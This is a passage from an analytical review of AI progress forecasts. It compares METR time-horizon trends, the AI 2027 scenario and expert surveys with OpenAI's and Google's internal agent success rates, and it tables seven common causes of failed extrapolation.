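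No model is known to have reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's measure by the scenario's date. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached it. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026, just over three months after the scenario's date. The scenario predicted that reaching 4 hours would take nine months from its publication, but it took twelve, so progress was about 75% as fast as predicted. An assessment made in August 2025 would have been much too pessimistic about this measure, because most of the growth came in the last few months.

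Experts who rely on judgment have tended to err in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, found that its experts had underestimated several benchmark results. Longer-term surveys can't be scored yet, but their forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. An unbiased forecaster should revise dates later about as often as earlier. Prediction markets and compute-based models have also shifted toward earlier dates. Still, the wording of a survey question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so the 13-year revision alone would be weak evidence.

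### Forecasts compared with work inside laboratories

All of these scores compare one benchmark result with another. Naam's November 2026 comparison instead uses tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google gave to AI agents in their daily work. Among models METR has tested, the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) doubles with every five additional ECI points. Naam used this rule to estimate horizons for newer models, then compared the estimates with the 80% horizons of agents working inside each company.

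| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in real work | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 9 minutes |
| Estimate from ECI, relative to real work | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Estimate from ECI | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |

Naam finds that, by the same measure, the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. He mentions no such adjustment for Google, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's agents were better. The ECI estimates are also uncertain, because a five-point error in a model's score would double or halve the ratio.

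OpenAI published its data in two *Research acceleration* posts (2026). The first, from September, covered January to July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The second post, from November, used a revised method and gave success rates up to October. Google's data cover only one period, so they don't give a growth rate.

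The success rates in OpenAI's update allow a rough calculation of growth. METR's formula for the chance of success has two unknowns, the horizon and the steepness of the curve. OpenAI gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which is enough to find both unknowns. The calculation below assumes the tasks last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
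|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, grew almost as fast inside OpenAI as on METR's benchmark, where it has doubled about every four months since 2023. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved most on longer tasks and their success rate therefore fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March but reduced them by only 37% by October. When success depends less on length, tasks have to be much shorter than the 50% horizon before agents complete 80% of them.

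Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% success is therefore compatible with fast growth at 50%. The 80% result is also less robust than the 50% result. The 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the calculation, and their growth rate depends heavily on how many failures were the agents' fault. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible and we exclude them, the October horizon rises from 16 to 26 minutes and the doubling time falls from 19 months to nine.

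OpenAI warned that part of the rise in agents' success rates may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Learning which tasks agents do well would raise the rates, while handing over harder work as the models improve would lower them.

The main reply to Naam is that benchmark time and workplace time measure different things. METR's task lengths are based on how long a skilled programmer new to the problem would take, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time OpenAI's own researchers would need, that difference alone could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Benchmark tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, while office work, as Lee notes, often depends on other people and on changing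 goals.

The gap did not surprise everyone. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. One of its answers was that time horizons differ by many orders of magnitude between kinds of task, so a short task in one field can be harder for AI than a long one in another. Todd's *The most important graph in AI* adds that METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. OpenAI's figures at 50% success agree with this, so AI may improve at roughly the same rate on real work as on the benchmark, even though its level of performance differs.

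None of METR's tasks were as messy as original research, however, and a small experiment suggests agents are still weak at such research. Researchers mainly at Princeton gave agents the questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents tended to abandon promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and they stopped after spending less than half of their API budget. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the agents' papers. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise finds no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish.

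Agents with a short horizon at 80% success can still be useful, because researchers can check the work and try again. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Naam's numbers are therefore strong evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a job a company can hand over unsupervised, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research.

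### Why forecasts fail

The failures in earlier sections and in these tests have seven main causes.

| Cause | Case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A short or chosen window | OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, which one huge training run made steeper | Refit without the largest run and from other starting dates |
| Catch-up growth | Anthropic's revenue, which slowed to OpenAI's pace after overtaking it | Compare with the growth of both companies combined |
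| A changed instrument | Horizons from METR's old and new tasks, joined into one series | Run several models on both versions |
| A proxy that parts from its target | Horizons estimated from ECI and applied to work at OpenAI | Measure a sample of the real work |
| An unseen ceiling | MMLU scores, which stalled because some questions are faulty | Have experts audit a sample of questions |
| A changed cause | The September 2024 backtest | Backtest from many dates, including the worst ones |
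| A shared dataset | Several forecasts that all rely on METR's horizons | Leave that dataset out and forecast again |

The causes of failed extrapolations often overlap. OpenAI's compute trend, for example, also included a kind of catch-up growth. Refitting the trend would have shown how much a single system influenced it, but not how soon the easy increases would run out.

A change in the cause of a trend is the hardest problem to catch in time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested an alarm that searches for a breakpoint after which growth is at least twice as fast. On simulated data with moderate noise, the alarm detected a doubling of growth within two to three months if progress sped up across all models. But it also went off in an average of 38% of simulations without acceleration. If growth really doubled in one period out of five and the alarm always detected it, then in 100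 periods it would go off correctly 20 times and falsely about 30 times. On the real data, measured growth was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just below the alarm's threshold of two, so the alarm would have missed the largest acceleration on record.

Relying on one dataset makes forecasts look more certain than they are. METR's trend lines, the AI 2027 horizon curves, the S-curves of Ge and colleagues and Naam's estimates all depend on METR's task results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from about 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and that most tasks of this length involve cybersecurity or machine learning. A developer could improve its horizon by training on similar problems, which would raise all of these forecasts. The new tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also moved the forecasts together. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore much weaker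 evidence than agreement between, say, METR's horizons and companies' own records of completed work.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasts have been too high as often as one would expect from the usual warnings about exponential growth, particularly when they extended a fast early rate or assumed that growth would accelerate. Extending OpenAI's compute trend to July 2025 gives a figure a thousand or more times the estimate for Grok 4, depending on the trend's starting point. AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and ChatGPT did not reach the projected billion weekly users by the end of that year.

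Forecasts based on long-term averages have more often been too low than too high, and so have companies' plans. Extrapolating METR's seven-month doubling time, for example, gave forecasts that were too low. In January 2026, a METR researcher forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March the researcher thought that was much too conservative. Anthropic passed its conservative revenue goal for the end of 2026 by April. The projection that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks by 2032 also looks too late, at least for benchmark tasks at 50% success. If the horizon has reached 40 hours, a working month is about two doublings away, and getting there would take until 2032 only if the doubling time lengthened to about two and a half years.

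Several expected slowdowns have not appeared either. METR's result for Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' single S-curve within two weeks of the date on their paper. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

Lohn and Musser's prediction that growth in training compute would have to slow was much more successful. They derived the limit from the cost of continuing the trend, whereas the S-curve's ceiling came from the shape of past data. This compares very few cases, but a slowdown forecast is easier to check when it includes a specific limit and an estimate of when growth will reach it.
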